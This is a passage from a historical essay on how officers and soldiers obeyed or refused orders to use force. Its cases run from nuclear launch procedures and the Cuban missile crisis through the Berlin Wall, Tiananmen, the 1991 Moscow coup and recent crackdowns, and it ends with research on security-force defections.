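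Other evidence suggests that the authority lay with headquarters. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The officer responsible for the weapon told him that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it "because we would go up with it if we did". However, according to the National Security Archive's 2012 posting, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

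Savitsky lacked authority to fire under either rule, because he had no permission from headquarters and no attack had breached his submarine's hull. He may still have been able to fire. The submarine was cut off from Moscow, so the rules depended on the officers aboard to enforce them, and it is unclear whether "could not be armed" referred to a lock or to a regulation.

If Ketov is right, Arkhipov's most valuable act was to look at the planes and see that they were not attacking. Much like Petrov, he judged whether an attack was real, and he may never have needed to use his vote.

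### The Okinawa claim

John Bordne, a former American airman, says that a launch order went out. Aaron Tovish, a disarmament campaigner, published Bordne's account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2015. Bordne served on Okinawa in a unit that operated Mace cruise missiles, each with a warhead of about a megaton. In the early hours of 28 October 1962, he says, a major at the missile operations centre radioed a coded message to the launch crews, and the codes matched those for a launch.

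The senior officer at Bordne's site, Captain William Bassett, noticed two problems with the order. The forces were at the second-highest level of alert, and a launch order should have come only at the highest. Most of his crew's targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett asked the centre to repeat the message, and the same order came back. A lieutenant in charge of other missiles wanted to obey it, so Bassett sent two armed airmen with instructions to shoot him if he tried to launch without proper authorisation. Bassett then told the major either to raise the alert level or to order the crews to stand down, and the major ordered them to stand down.

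Bassett died in 2011. Bordne is the only witness who has told the story publicly under his own name, and no public document confirms his account. A Japanese journalist found another veteran who supported parts of it anonymously. In December 2015, other veterans of the missile group told the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the incident had not happened and that their launch procedures did not work as Bordne described.

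Their denial does not settle the matter, because men on other shifts might not have known, and Bordne says Bassett told his crew never to discuss it. But an order sent to several crews, followed by an armed stand-off, should have left more witnesses. The claim is too weak to establish that a launch was refused. If it is true, Bassett not only withheld his own consent but also compared the order with other things he knew, made his superior correct it, and threatened force against an officer who was ready to follow it.

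### How missile crews vote

American designers did not want to rely on someone like Bassett being on duty. The two-person rule requires each person to know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong, so a guard who can't tell a test procedure from a launch procedure does not qualify. Officers control land-based Minuteman missiles from underground capsules called launch centres. The crew of two must operate their keys and switches together, and the controls are arranged so that one person cannot work them all.

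One officer can therefore block their own crew's launch command, but other crews can still launch the missiles. A Minuteman squadron has fifty silos and five launch centres, each responsible for ten missiles but able to command all fifty. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and votes from two centres are enough, even if the other three crews refuse.

A single vote starts a timer, and any other crew can cancel the launch before it runs out. If no crew cancels, the missiles launch. This arrangement protects against one rogue crew and allows one surviving crew to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the other four. But a crew that objects to an order from the president cannot cancel the launch once two other crews have voted for it.

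Four willing officers can therefore launch a squadron's missiles. To prevent a launch, at least one officer in each of four capsules would have to refuse, and one of those crews would also have to cancel the fifth crew's vote. They would all have to decide within a few minutes, from a short coded message that contains no reasons. Stopping one squadron would not stop the other squadrons or the submarines.

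### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver explained why anyone would build a system like this. He described an "always/never" problem. The weapons must always fire when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise, whether by accident, through theft or because an officer has gone mad. Measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that keeps out a rogue crew also stops a loyal crew that has lost the code.

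Every veto makes a valid launch easier to prevent. Requiring all five launch centres to agree would make a wrongful launch much less likely, but an enemy could then disable the squadron by destroying one of them. To a planner, a crew that refuses a valid order is a failure, like a broken cable. If enemies come to expect such failures, the threat of retaliation deters them less.

The armed forces have often cared more about "always". Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had for years kept the unlock codes for its missiles set to eight zeros. He said civilian leaders had insisted on the locks, and the command did not want the locks to slow down a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Whichever account is right, the people responsible for firing the weapons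 have an incentive to resist safeguards that get in the way.

### The major who asked

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a Minuteman launch officer. He had served for 21 years and had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The codes could prove that an order was authentic, but not that it was lawful or sane. Hering said he was willing to launch but wanted to know what safeguards applied to the president.

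The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he could not get an answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At his appeal before a board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, his career ended, and he later worked as a truck driver.

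The Air Force had a reasonable argument. A lieutenant in a capsule knows almost nothing about what is happening in Washington, and if every crew judged the president's sanity for itself, nobody could rely on the force to fire at all. But Hering's question had no good answer, because nobody else in the chain had the job of judging the president either. The military removed the one officer known to have raised the matter, and others in training could see that asking might get them removed too. Missile crews may therefore include fewer people willing to refuse than the officer corps as a whole, which makes them a poor place to look for a check on the president.

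### Schlesinger and Milley

Two senior officials tried to add a check near the top. Defense Secretary Schlesinger reportedly gave instructions in August 1974 to check strange orders with him, when Nixon was days from resigning and aides worried about his drinking and state of mind. Seymour Hersh reported in *The Atlantic* in 1983 that Schlesinger raised the matter with General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and that Schlesinger also feared Nixon might call out troops to keep himself in office.

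It is doubtful that Schlesinger's instruction would have stopped a nuclear launch. No one has shown that he put it in writing. It could have worked only if the officers on duty in the war room had heard about it and were willing to delay a president's order. Nixon never ordered a launch, so the instruction was never tested.

General Mark Milley, a later chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke to the war-room officers directly. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa describe a meeting on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. Milley went through the launch procedure with the officers, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood. The book compares this with what Schlesinger did.

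Milley gave the Senate a milder account in September 2021. He said that the president alone can order a launch, that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health, and that he had not tried to put himself into the chain of command. He said he had only made sure that everyone knew the existing procedure, which includes consulting the chairman. The two accounts differ more about what he meant than about what he said. By law the chairman advises the president and commands no forces. Reminding officers to set up a conference call is within his role, but telling them not to act without him would give him a veto that Congress never granted.

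Alexander Vindman, a retired army officer who had testified against Trump in the first impeachment inquiry, said that if the reports about Milley were true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. One can make this objection without thinking well of the president. Voters can remove a president and Congress can impeach one, but neither chose the general, and the next general to decide that a president is unfit may be wrong. Feaver has argued in his work on civilian control that elected leaders have a "right to be wrong". That principle is hardest to defend in the case of nuclear war, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

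Schlesinger was in a better position than Milley because he was a civilian and, for most military operations, was already in the chain of command between the president and the commanders. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 to make a check of this kind official. Before the military carried out an order to use nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. This would leave the decision with civilians, and it would do little harm on the "always" side, because a country that is striking first does not have warheads arriving in fifteen minutes. A president could still get around the check by appointing a defense secretary and an attorney general who would approve any order.

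## Why did the border guards not shoot when the Berlin Wall opened?

On the night of 9 November 1989, East German guards let thousands of people through the Berlin Wall without firing a shot. The government had already backed away from violence a month earlier in Leipzig, where the danger of a massacre was probably greater.

The Socialist Unity Party (SED) ruled East Germany with the help of a large secret police force, the Stasi. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West. Others stayed and protested. In Leipzig they marched on Mondays after prayers for peace in the city's churches. According to *October 9, 1989*, a history published by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig's former Stasi headquarters, the government wanted to end these marches for good on 9 October and openly threatened to use firearms. Three days earlier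 the local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism, with weapons if necessary. *9 October in Leipzig* describes the letter as written to order.

About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen waited in the city. Many marchers feared a repeat of the killings around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June. The day before, the party's leader, Erich Honecker, had told district officials to prevent any further unrest. That meant stopping the march, but no one has found an order to shoot.

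Some local officials had already begun to break ranks. That afternoon Kurt Masur, the conductor of Leipzig's main orchestra, called three party secretaries to his home and warned them that firing into the crowd could start a civil war. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they did not dispute this. They joined him in a statement promising dialogue and calling for calm, which local radio broadcast before the march.

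At least 70,000 people came, almost nine for every member of the security forces. The police chief suggested a retreat, but Honecker could not be reached. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, who said he would call back. The marchers were getting close to the forces at the railway station, so at about 6:35 p.m. Hackenberg and the police chief stopped waiting and pulled their men back. Krenz rang roughly three-quarters of an hour later to approve the retreat, when most of the crowd had already gone past, though his supporters later claimed that he had personally prevented bloodshed.

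The Leipzig commanders had instructions to stop the march and enough armed men to try, but they backed down without permission. This is a better example of people checking state violence by refusing to carry it out than anything that happened at the Wall. But the commanders were badly outnumbered, and nobody in Berlin was willing to tell them to attack. If Honecker had come to the telephone and insisted, they might have obeyed him.

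Leaders in Berlin had their own reasons to avoid bloodshed. Hans-Hermann Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall* describes a state close to bankruptcy. Its planners thought only West German loans could keep it solvent, and shooting demonstrators would have ended any chance of them. On 13 October Honecker banned the use of firearms against demonstrators in Leipzig. The Politburo removed him four days later and Krenz took over. Martial law remained an unspoken option, but the protests were getting too big to suppress. In the six days to 4 November, the Stasi counted 1.4 million people at 210 demonstrations.

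### Four hours at Bornholmer Strasse

Krenz had promised to make travel easier. On 9 November four officials drafted a rule that would let people apply for visas to visit the West or to leave for good. Most East Germans had no passport and would have had to wait at least four weeks for a visa. The officials wanted to announce the rule at four the next morning, after the border posts had received their instructions. But Krenz gave the text to Günter Schabowski, the party's spokesman, who had missed the discussions and had not read it properly. At about 7 p.m., on live television, a journalist asked Schabowski when the rule would take effect. He looked through his papers and answered, "Immediately, without delay!"

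Lieutenant Colonel Harald Jäger, the senior Stasi officer on duty at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, was eating dinner there. He shouted "Bullshit!" at the television and rang his superior, Colonel Rudi Ziegenhorn, who told him that nothing had changed. Jäger recalled in an account broadcast by KALW (2014) that Ziegenhorn asked whether he was really calling about "this nonsense".

By 7:30 there were 50 to 100 people at the barrier, according to Orte der Einheit's *Bornholmer Straße*. Jäger asked them to come back the next day, but they stayed. At eight o'clock the main West German news programme, which many East Germans watched, reported that the border was opening, and the crowd grew into the thousands. Jäger had between 35 and 60 men, depending on the account. They had pistols, and there were machine guns at the post. He rang Ziegenhorn about 30 times that night, by his own estimate, but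 Ziegenhorn could not get a decision either. The party's Central Committee met until 8:45, and its members did not know what Schabowski had set off.

The historian Mary Elise Sarotte thinks one call was decisive (*The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, 2018). Ziegenhorn let Jäger listen in silently while he spoke to his own superiors. One of them, unaware that Jäger was on the line, asked whether Jäger could assess the situation realistically or was "simply a coward". Then the line went dead. Jäger had been on duty for more than twelve hours. He also feared that he had cancer and was expecting test results the next day.

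At 9:20 Ziegenhorn told Jäger to let the loudest people out, but not back in. The guards stamped their identity cards, which took away their citizenship without their knowledge. The rest of the crowd saw that shouting worked and shouted louder. Some of those who left were young parents who had only wanted a quick look at West Berlin. When they came back, the guards told them they could not go home to their children. Jäger had orders to keep them out, but he let them in, and then let in others who asked. He did not bother to tell Ziegenhorn.

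By 11:15 the crowd filled the surrounding streets and had pushed aside a fence. Jäger asked his men whether they should shoot all these people or open up. Time's *Nov. 9, 1989* presents this as a rhetorical question that he kept shouting at them. Shortly before 11:30 he rang Ziegenhorn to say he was ending all controls. Ziegenhorn objected, and Jäger hung up. About 20,000 people crossed the bridge into West Berlin in the next 45 minutes. Most other inner-city crossings had opened by midnight.

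### What orders did the guards have?

There is no evidence that anyone ordered the border guards to shoot on the night the Wall opened, and by then the government's policy was not to shoot. Dwarkesh Patel, however, wrote that the Wall fell because the guards "refused to shoot down their fellow countrymen".

The guards' standing instructions, dating from October 1961, allowed them to shoot to arrest someone who ignored a call to stop or a warning shot, if there was no other way to make the arrest. The rules permitted shooting but did not require it, so officials were right in a narrow legal sense when they later insisted that East Germany had never had a firing order. But Hertle (1999), in *Prämien für Todesschützen* ("Bonuses for Deadly Marksmen"), argues that this made little difference in practice. Well into the 1980s, officers told guards daily to arrest or "destroy" anyone who violated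 the border. The leaders suspended shooting for short periods when it would have embarrassed them, such as during state visits.

On 5 February 1989 Chris Gueffroy, who was 20, and a friend tried to cross the Wall in Berlin, reportedly because they had heard that guards no longer fired. They were running towards the last fence when guards opened fire. Gueffroy was shot in the chest and died within minutes. He was the last person shot dead at the Wall. His friend was wounded in the foot and sentenced to three years in prison. Three weeks before the shooting, East Germany had signed an international agreement recognising everyone's right to leave their country. The killing caused an outcry abroad, and the leaders feared for the country's credit in the West.

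Honecker then ended the shooting with a spoken instruction. The Stasi Mediathek's *Protokoll über die Rücksprache beim Minister für Nationale Verteidigung* records that he told Krenz, who told the deputy defence minister on 2 April. The border troops received the instruction on 3 April. The defence minister had publicly denied that a firing order existed, and Honecker reasoned that the minister would lose credibility if guards shot at people fleeing.

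Five days later a passport controller at another Berlin crossing fired a warning shot at two men trying to run through. Passport controllers wore border guard uniforms but worked for the Stasi, which had not been told about the change and then quickly informed its staff. Jäger and his passport controllers belonged to the same service, so by the time the Wall opened they had presumably known for seven months that they were not supposed to shoot. The order, as passed down to ordinary guards, allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, according to the Stasi Mediathek's *Befehl an die Grenztruppen über das Aussetzen des Schusswaffengebrauchs*, a report from 12 April. On 3 November Krenz also banned the use of firearms against demonstrators in East Berlin, ahead of a huge rally the next day.

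Jäger disobeyed orders to keep the gate shut and to stop people from coming back. Nobody had ordered violence, but it was a real possibility. His men could not have held back tens of thousands of people for long without using their weapons. He was afraid that people in the crowd would grab the guns, and the emergency exception might have covered a guard who fired in panic. Sarotte reports that other Stasi officers later recalled being anxious to start "spraying bullets".

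It is less clear that Jäger was necessary. Hertle says that the guards gave way to the crowd, "fearing for their lives", and one of Jäger's colleagues thought the crowd would hang them from the flagpole if they fired. Guards at other crossings gave way within about half an hour of Jäger, so the Wall would probably have opened soon without him, though news from Bornholmer Strasse may have influenced some of them. The officer in charge mattered much more to whether people died there first, and Sarotte argues that a different officer might have produced a very different night.

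In The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014), Jäger himself says that the citizens who gathered that evening opened the Wall and that he deserves credit only for the lack of bloodshed. According to The Independent, he cried that night out of humiliation and defeat. He did not describe his decision to open the gate as a triumph of conscience. If his superiors had treated him better, or his doctors had told him sooner that he did not have cancer, he might have kept the gate shut longer.

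The government could still have tried to close the border again, but everyone above Jäger who could have ordered violence afterwards also chose not to. Krenz (1989) reported to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, the next day that about 60,000 people had crossed into West Berlin and 45,000 had already returned. Hertle's shorter article, *The Fall of the Berlin Wall*, notes that the army put elite units on higher alert around midday on 10 November but never deployed them. Gorbachev had slept through the night's events and strongly advised against bloodshed when he heard about them.

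### The guards' record before 1989

Guards at the Wall had been shooting people for 28 years. At least 140 people died there between 1961 and 1989, according to Chronik der Mauer's *Victims at the Wall*. *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989* (Hertle and Nooke, 2011) breaks down the 138 deaths confirmed by then in a joint project with the Berlin Wall Memorial. One hundred of the dead were trying to escape, and 67 of those 100 died from gunfire. Another 30 had no intention of escaping, and eight were border guards. Along the whole border, including the frontier between the two German states, more than 200 people were shot dead while fleeing.

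Guards shot people who posed no threat. In 1968 they fired 17 shots at Elke and Dieter Weckeiser, a married couple who had reached only the first barbed wire, and killed them both. The guards later admitted that they had not needed to shoot. In 1966 guards shot and killed two boys, aged ten and thirteen, who were trying to escape together. The Stasi told the younger boy's grandmother that he had drowned, and the older boy's mother that an electric shock had killed him.

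These figures leave out the guards who missed on purpose or looked away, because those guards had good reason to keep quiet. In April 1989 the Stasi minister, Erich Mielke, complained to his staff about men who fired seventy shots and still let the target get across. That could have been bad aim, but some guards later said they had missed deliberately.

The authorities worked hard to prevent such quiet refusals. Guards worked in pairs, and officers kept changing the pairings so that no guard could be sure of his partner. The Stasi recruited informers among the troops and had a special unit whose members posed as ordinary border soldiers. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported a 1973 order for this unit to shoot guards who tried to flee, even if they had women and children with them. In 1974 Honecker told the National Defence Council that guards should use their weapons ruthlessly and that those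 who did so successfully should be commended. The guards involved in Gueffroy's death each received a decoration and a bonus of 150 marks.

Many guards fled anyway. Conrad Schumann jumped over the barbed wire in Berlin two days after construction began, and a photograph of his leap became famous. By some estimates, about 2,500 border guards reached the West after 1961, most of them in the early years. Ten of the people who died trying to escape at the Wall were military deserters, and armed deserters killed three of the eight guards who died there.

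The state took these precautions because it did not trust its guards, and the desertions show that it had good reason, but the precautions mostly worked. A guard who did not want to kill could flee at the risk of his life, or aim badly and hope that his partner did not notice, but few refused openly. The same force had killed Gueffroy nine months before the peaceful night of 9 November, and its orders had changed in between.

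### What the courts decided about conscience

After reunification, German courts had to decide whether guards were guilty of killing people East German law had allowed them to shoot. The first trial was about Gueffroy's death. In January 1992 a Berlin court sentenced Ingo Heinrich, who had fired the fatal shot, to three and a half years in prison. The judge said that not everything legal is right, and that nobody could ignore his conscience when killing people on behalf of those in power. A court later reduced the sentence to a suspended term of two years.

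The main precedent came in November 1992, in the case of two guards who had shot 20-year-old Michael-Horst Schmidt in 1984 as he climbed the Wall on a ladder. The guards relied on East Germany's 1982 border law. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, ruled that a law that put preventing escape above an unarmed person's life was too unjust to excuse the killing. The guards' orders did not excuse them either. Under the rule the court applied, a soldier who obeys an order is guilty only if he knows the act is criminal or if this is obvious from what he knows. The judges decided that it was obvious, even to young men who had grown up with the government's propaganda.

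This is close to the idea of a manifestly unlawful order, and it is a lot to expect of a conscript. His officers had told him that shooting was lawful, his state rewarded it, and the man beside him might report him if he missed. Critics also objected that the courts were punishing acts that had been legal when the guards committed them. Germany's constitutional court upheld the convictions in 1996. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2001, in the case of a guard who had killed a swimmer in 1972. It said that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated human rights.

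The courts expected guards to refuse to shoot, but their sentences reflected how little freedom the guards had. Berlin courts convicted about 80 former border soldiers, and nearly all received suspended sentences. The courts put most of the blame on the leaders who had made refusal so difficult, and punished them more severely. Krenz received six and a half years in prison. The trial court found him partly responsible for four deaths, including Gueffroy's, because he had taken part in decisions of the Politburo and the National Defence Council, according to a judgment published by HRR-Strafrecht.

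### A fence that fired by itself

On the border between the two German states, East Germany also used a weapon that needed no guard to operate it. The SM-70 was a metal cone packed with explosive and sharp steel fragments. Border troops began mounting these devices on the fence around 1971, at several heights, with wires running alongside. Disturbing a wire set off the charge, which sprayed fragments along the fence. By the early 1980s, East Germany had roughly 60,000 of them along more than 400 kilometres of border. The devices fired without anyone deciding to shoot a particular person, and animals set them off too.

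East Germany kept its self-firing SM-70 devices secret until 1976, when Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in the West, removed two of them from the fence. A Stasi squad shot him dead when he returned for a third. Hertle counts 45 people killed by mines and self-firing devices, and at least 150 injured, many of them maimed. A table in a Klett schoolbook attributes 33 deaths to mines. If the two counts are comparable, the SM-70 killed about a dozen people. Guards killed far more people with rifles, although the fence may also have deterred many from trying to escape.

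Saving manpower is a simpler explanation for the SM-70 than distrust of the guards. The frontier was almost 1,400 kilometres long, and a device that covers a stretch of fence day and night reduces the number of guards needed, even if they are all loyal. East Germany had also laid ordinary mines there since the early 1960s, so the SM-70 was an improvement on an existing method. Still, the leaders clearly worried about guards who might desert, miss on purpose or feel sorry for someone, and the device avoided those risks.

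Berlin is the best evidence that unreliable guards were not the main reason for the SM-70. Guards there could reach the West in seconds, so a government that mainly wanted to replace them should have put the SM-70 on the Wall first. East Germany never did, probably because West Berliners and foreign journalists would have watched it kill people. Instead it improved the barriers, added electronic alarms and guarded the approaches more heavily, which saved lives by stopping people before a guard had to decide whether to shoot. Hertle and Nooke give these changes most of the credit for the fall in deaths, from 119 in the years up to 1975 to 19 from 1976 onwards. They also credit the Helsinki Accords of 1975, an international agreement after which more people applied to emigrate instead of trying to escape.

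Honecker announced in 1983 that East Germany would remove the SM-70s, and troops had taken down the last of them by the end of November 1984. West Germany had guaranteed a loan of a billion marks in 1983, and many people assume that the removal was part of what East Germany gave in return, though a new UN convention restricting mines also gave Honecker a reason. Taking down the devices took about a year, whereas in 1989 he stopped the guards from shooting with a single conversation. In the spring of 1989, however, the border troops were still planning to replace guards' judgement with machinery. They wanted to install infrared barriers and vibration sensors in the 1990s, to keep the border just as closed while giving the West fewer shootings to complain about.

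## What happens when soldiers are ordered to fire on crowds?

Six months before the Berlin Wall opened, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. Other officers led them, and the army killed hundreds of people. Two years later in Moscow, Soviet commanders held back from storming the parliament, and the coup they were supposed to carry out collapsed.

### The general who would not lead

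In the spring of 1989 students calling for political reform occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. On 17 May China's paramount leader, Deng Xiaoping, decided to impose martial law. The next afternoon the Beijing Military Region summoned Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, based about 90 miles south of the capital. Xu came straight from hospital, where he had passed a kidney stone the day before.

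A six-hour video of Xu Qinxian's 1990 court-martial surfaced online in November 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) condenses it in English. Xu was ordered to bring 15,000 soldiers into Beijing by 20 May 1989, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. When he asked what "other weapons" meant, a superior told him heavy machine guns. Xu said he disagreed, arguing that this was a mass political movement and the leaders should deal with it politically. If they needed force, he said, the police would be enough, and if they insisted on using the army, it should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He could not see how soldiers could carry out the task when "good people and bad people are mixed together", and he said that whoever carried it out might become "a sinner of history". He added that the superiors who had appointed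 him could also dismiss him.

The prosecutors' more serious accusation was that Xu had said such an order should come from the state, not the Communist Party. The Chinese army answers to the party, so this would have challenged the whole system. Xu denied saying it, though he admitted suggesting that the legislature could discuss the matter. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, finds Xu's version plausible but notes that Xu had good reason to play down his words in court.

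Xu also told the court that his army should carry out the order, and that only he was unwilling to take part. He telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar that same afternoon. According to Torigian, fellow officers then persuaded Xu to lead, and on 19 May he was giving instructions for the move. But Yang Shangkun, who ran the party's military commission for Deng, had removed him the night before. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reports that Xu refused to lead armed troops into the capital, but does not mention the change of mind. It quotes him telling a historian that he would "rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history". Xu went to prison for four years.

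Nobody had told Xu to shoot anyone. According to a scholar who took part in the protests, the leaders approved live fire only on the evening of 3 June, more than two weeks later. Xu refused an order that he expected to end in bloodshed, and the bloodshed happened despite his refusal.

### Why the killing went ahead

The 38th Group Army set off without Xu on 20 May, and crowds blocked its way. Residents surrounded other units too, and the crowds delayed the crackdown more than Xu had. Chen Guang, a 17-year-old soldier from the countryside, spent three days stuck on one of the main avenues while students brought food, escorted soldiers to the toilet and argued with them on the way. His commanders worried that the men might waver, so they pulled them out. Many of the soldiers cried as they left.

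The army used the delay to prepare its soldiers. For about ten days, officers in camps outside the city taught them that a small minority was trying to overthrow the party. Jacobs and Buckley put the total force at 180,000 to 250,000 soldiers, drawn from across the country. Xu's defiance may have enlarged this force by frightening party elders into mobilising more troops. Rumours spread that the 38th's officers had resigned en masse, so they had to assemble, condemn their former commander and swear obedience.

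On 3 June the troops received orders to retake the square by morning "at any cost". They had few shields and little tear gas, and nobody told them clearly when they could shoot. Wang Yongli, who was riding with the 38th, recalled that some civilians threw bricks and attacked vehicles with iron bars. He said that frightened, furious soldiers fired first into the air and then at people, and that "No one said to shoot." Estimates of the number killed range from hundreds to thousands.

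One commander, Xu Feng, seems to have kept his division of the 39th Group Army out of the crackdown. After learning that troops were killing people, he stayed in the eastern suburbs and pretended that his radio had broken. A former soldier in the division remembers callers frantically asking where it was. Xu's decision probably spared some lives, but Deng had enough other divisions to take the square.

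Many officers had misgivings, and seven retired generals signed a petition against using the army. But a source told American military intelligence that "reluctance does not mean disobedience", according to a cable published in the National Security Archive's *Tiananmen at 25 Years* (2014). According to an analysis in Air & Space Forces Magazine, officers preferred enforcing a bad policy to letting the army split and fight itself. Torigian adds that Deng had enormous personal authority, and that officers who had devoted their lives to the party felt that defying him would mean rejecting the party.

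### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power from Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The coup, whose leaders included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, lasted two days. Their main opponent was Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who was in the republic's parliament building, the White House, while a crowd grew outside.

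The popular explanation is that soldiers refused to attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, Yeltsin says that KGB officials bullied about 20 commanders of the Alpha Group, an elite anti-terrorist unit, one at a time and then together in a gym, threatening them with court-martial and execution. He says that every commander refused, and that their superiors had to postpone the attack four times, from six in the evening to three in the morning. A National Security Archive posting also says that key army units disobeyed orders and sided with Yeltsin.

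*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, gives a much less heroic account. When Yazov told his generals about the state of emergency, apparently none of them objected. Tanks entered Moscow as ordered. At midday on 20 August, Pavel Grachev, head of the airborne troops, helped plan the assault on the White House. He later testified that he had thought it a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. Meanwhile, he and the air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were promising Yeltsin that they would defy an order to attack. Few units had changed sides by that night, when Yazov heard how big the crowd was, took Shaposhnikov's advice and told the troops to halt.

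Grachev's stories do not fit together well. The journalist Alexander Golts reports in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (The Moscow Times, 2011) that Grachev claimed he and all his deputies had refused to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of 19 August. If so, it is odd that he sat quietly through a planning meeting the next day. Golts thinks Grachev wanted to end up on the winning side. He did, and he and Shaposhnikov were soon running the defence ministry. Both men had reason to exaggerate their resistance, and Yeltsin had reason to flatter the units he now needed.

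The commanders moved their troops as ordered but stalled over using them. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles in a nearby tunnel, and The Moscow Times (2019) says the deaths seemed to bring everyone to their senses. The decisive person was Yazov, one of the plotters. The crowd persuaded him that an attack would cause a massacre and perhaps a civil war, and he had reason to doubt that his generals would carry it out.

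Soviet soldiers had fired on civilians before, in Novocherkassk in 1962 and in the Caucasus and the Baltic republics in the last years of the Soviet Union. Golts thinks the later killings changed the army's attitude because politicians blamed the officers for them. The general who broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989 became the scapegoat for the deaths. Alexander Lebed, a paratroop commander whom Grachev sent to the White House in 1991, recalled that from 1988 his orders to deploy against civilians came only by telephone. The plotters of 1991 would not put their orders in writing either. Xu had told his superiors that a written order would be better, though he claimed in court that this was only because he had a poor memory.

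The plotters were also in a much weaker position than Deng. Their right to give orders was doubtful, and officers who deserted them could join an elected president. Deng had no such rival, and he had two weeks to dismiss a general and bring in other armies. The plotters had only a few days and depended on a handful of units near Moscow.

### Bangladesh, Madagascar and Iran

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh began protesting against job quotas, and the government of Sheikh Hasina responded with lethal force. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by security forces. On the night of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided in an online meeting that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, according to Reuters. He told Hasina's office, and she fled to India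 the next day. Police still shot dozens of people in one district of Dhaka that afternoon.

In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began in September 2025, and the UN counted at least 22 deaths in the first days. On 11 October soldiers of CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, called on the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, and joined the demonstrators. The next day the unit said it was taking command of the armed forces. President Andry Rajoelina left the country. Parliament impeached him on 14 October, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. CAPSAT's refusal in 2025 probably saved lives, but it also started a coup.

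Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 3 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that rioters must be put in their place. On 8 and 9 January the authorities cut off the internet, and the police, the Revolutionary Guards and the Guards' volunteer militia, the Basij, fired on crowds in many cities. The government later put the number of dead at 3,117, while HRANA, a monitoring group based in the United States, counted more than twice as many. The government stayed in power, and few members of its forces appear to have defected. However, the blackout would have hidden small defections, and police who deliberately aimed high had good reason not to tell anyone.

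### Do defections bring governments down?

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Campaigns that were mainly non-violent succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan also reported that non-violent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This is presumably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that campaigns without defections succeeded at most about 2 per cent of the time.

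Even so, the figure does not show that defections caused the successes, because soldiers also desert governments that are already losing. Suppose that, of 100 campaigns, 50 will win and 50 will lose whatever the soldiers do. Soldiers can often see who is winning, so they defect in 30 of the winning campaigns and 5 of the losing ones. Campaigns with defections then succeed 86 per cent of the time (30 out of 35), compared with 31 per cent for those without (20 out of 65), even though the defections had no effect on the outcomes.

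Real soldiers seem to behave a little like this. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had lived through several coups. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They joined the side they expected to win, partly to protect their men. Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology, since seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, for instance, officers abandoned a promising coup once the emperor, whom they considered divine, condemned it.

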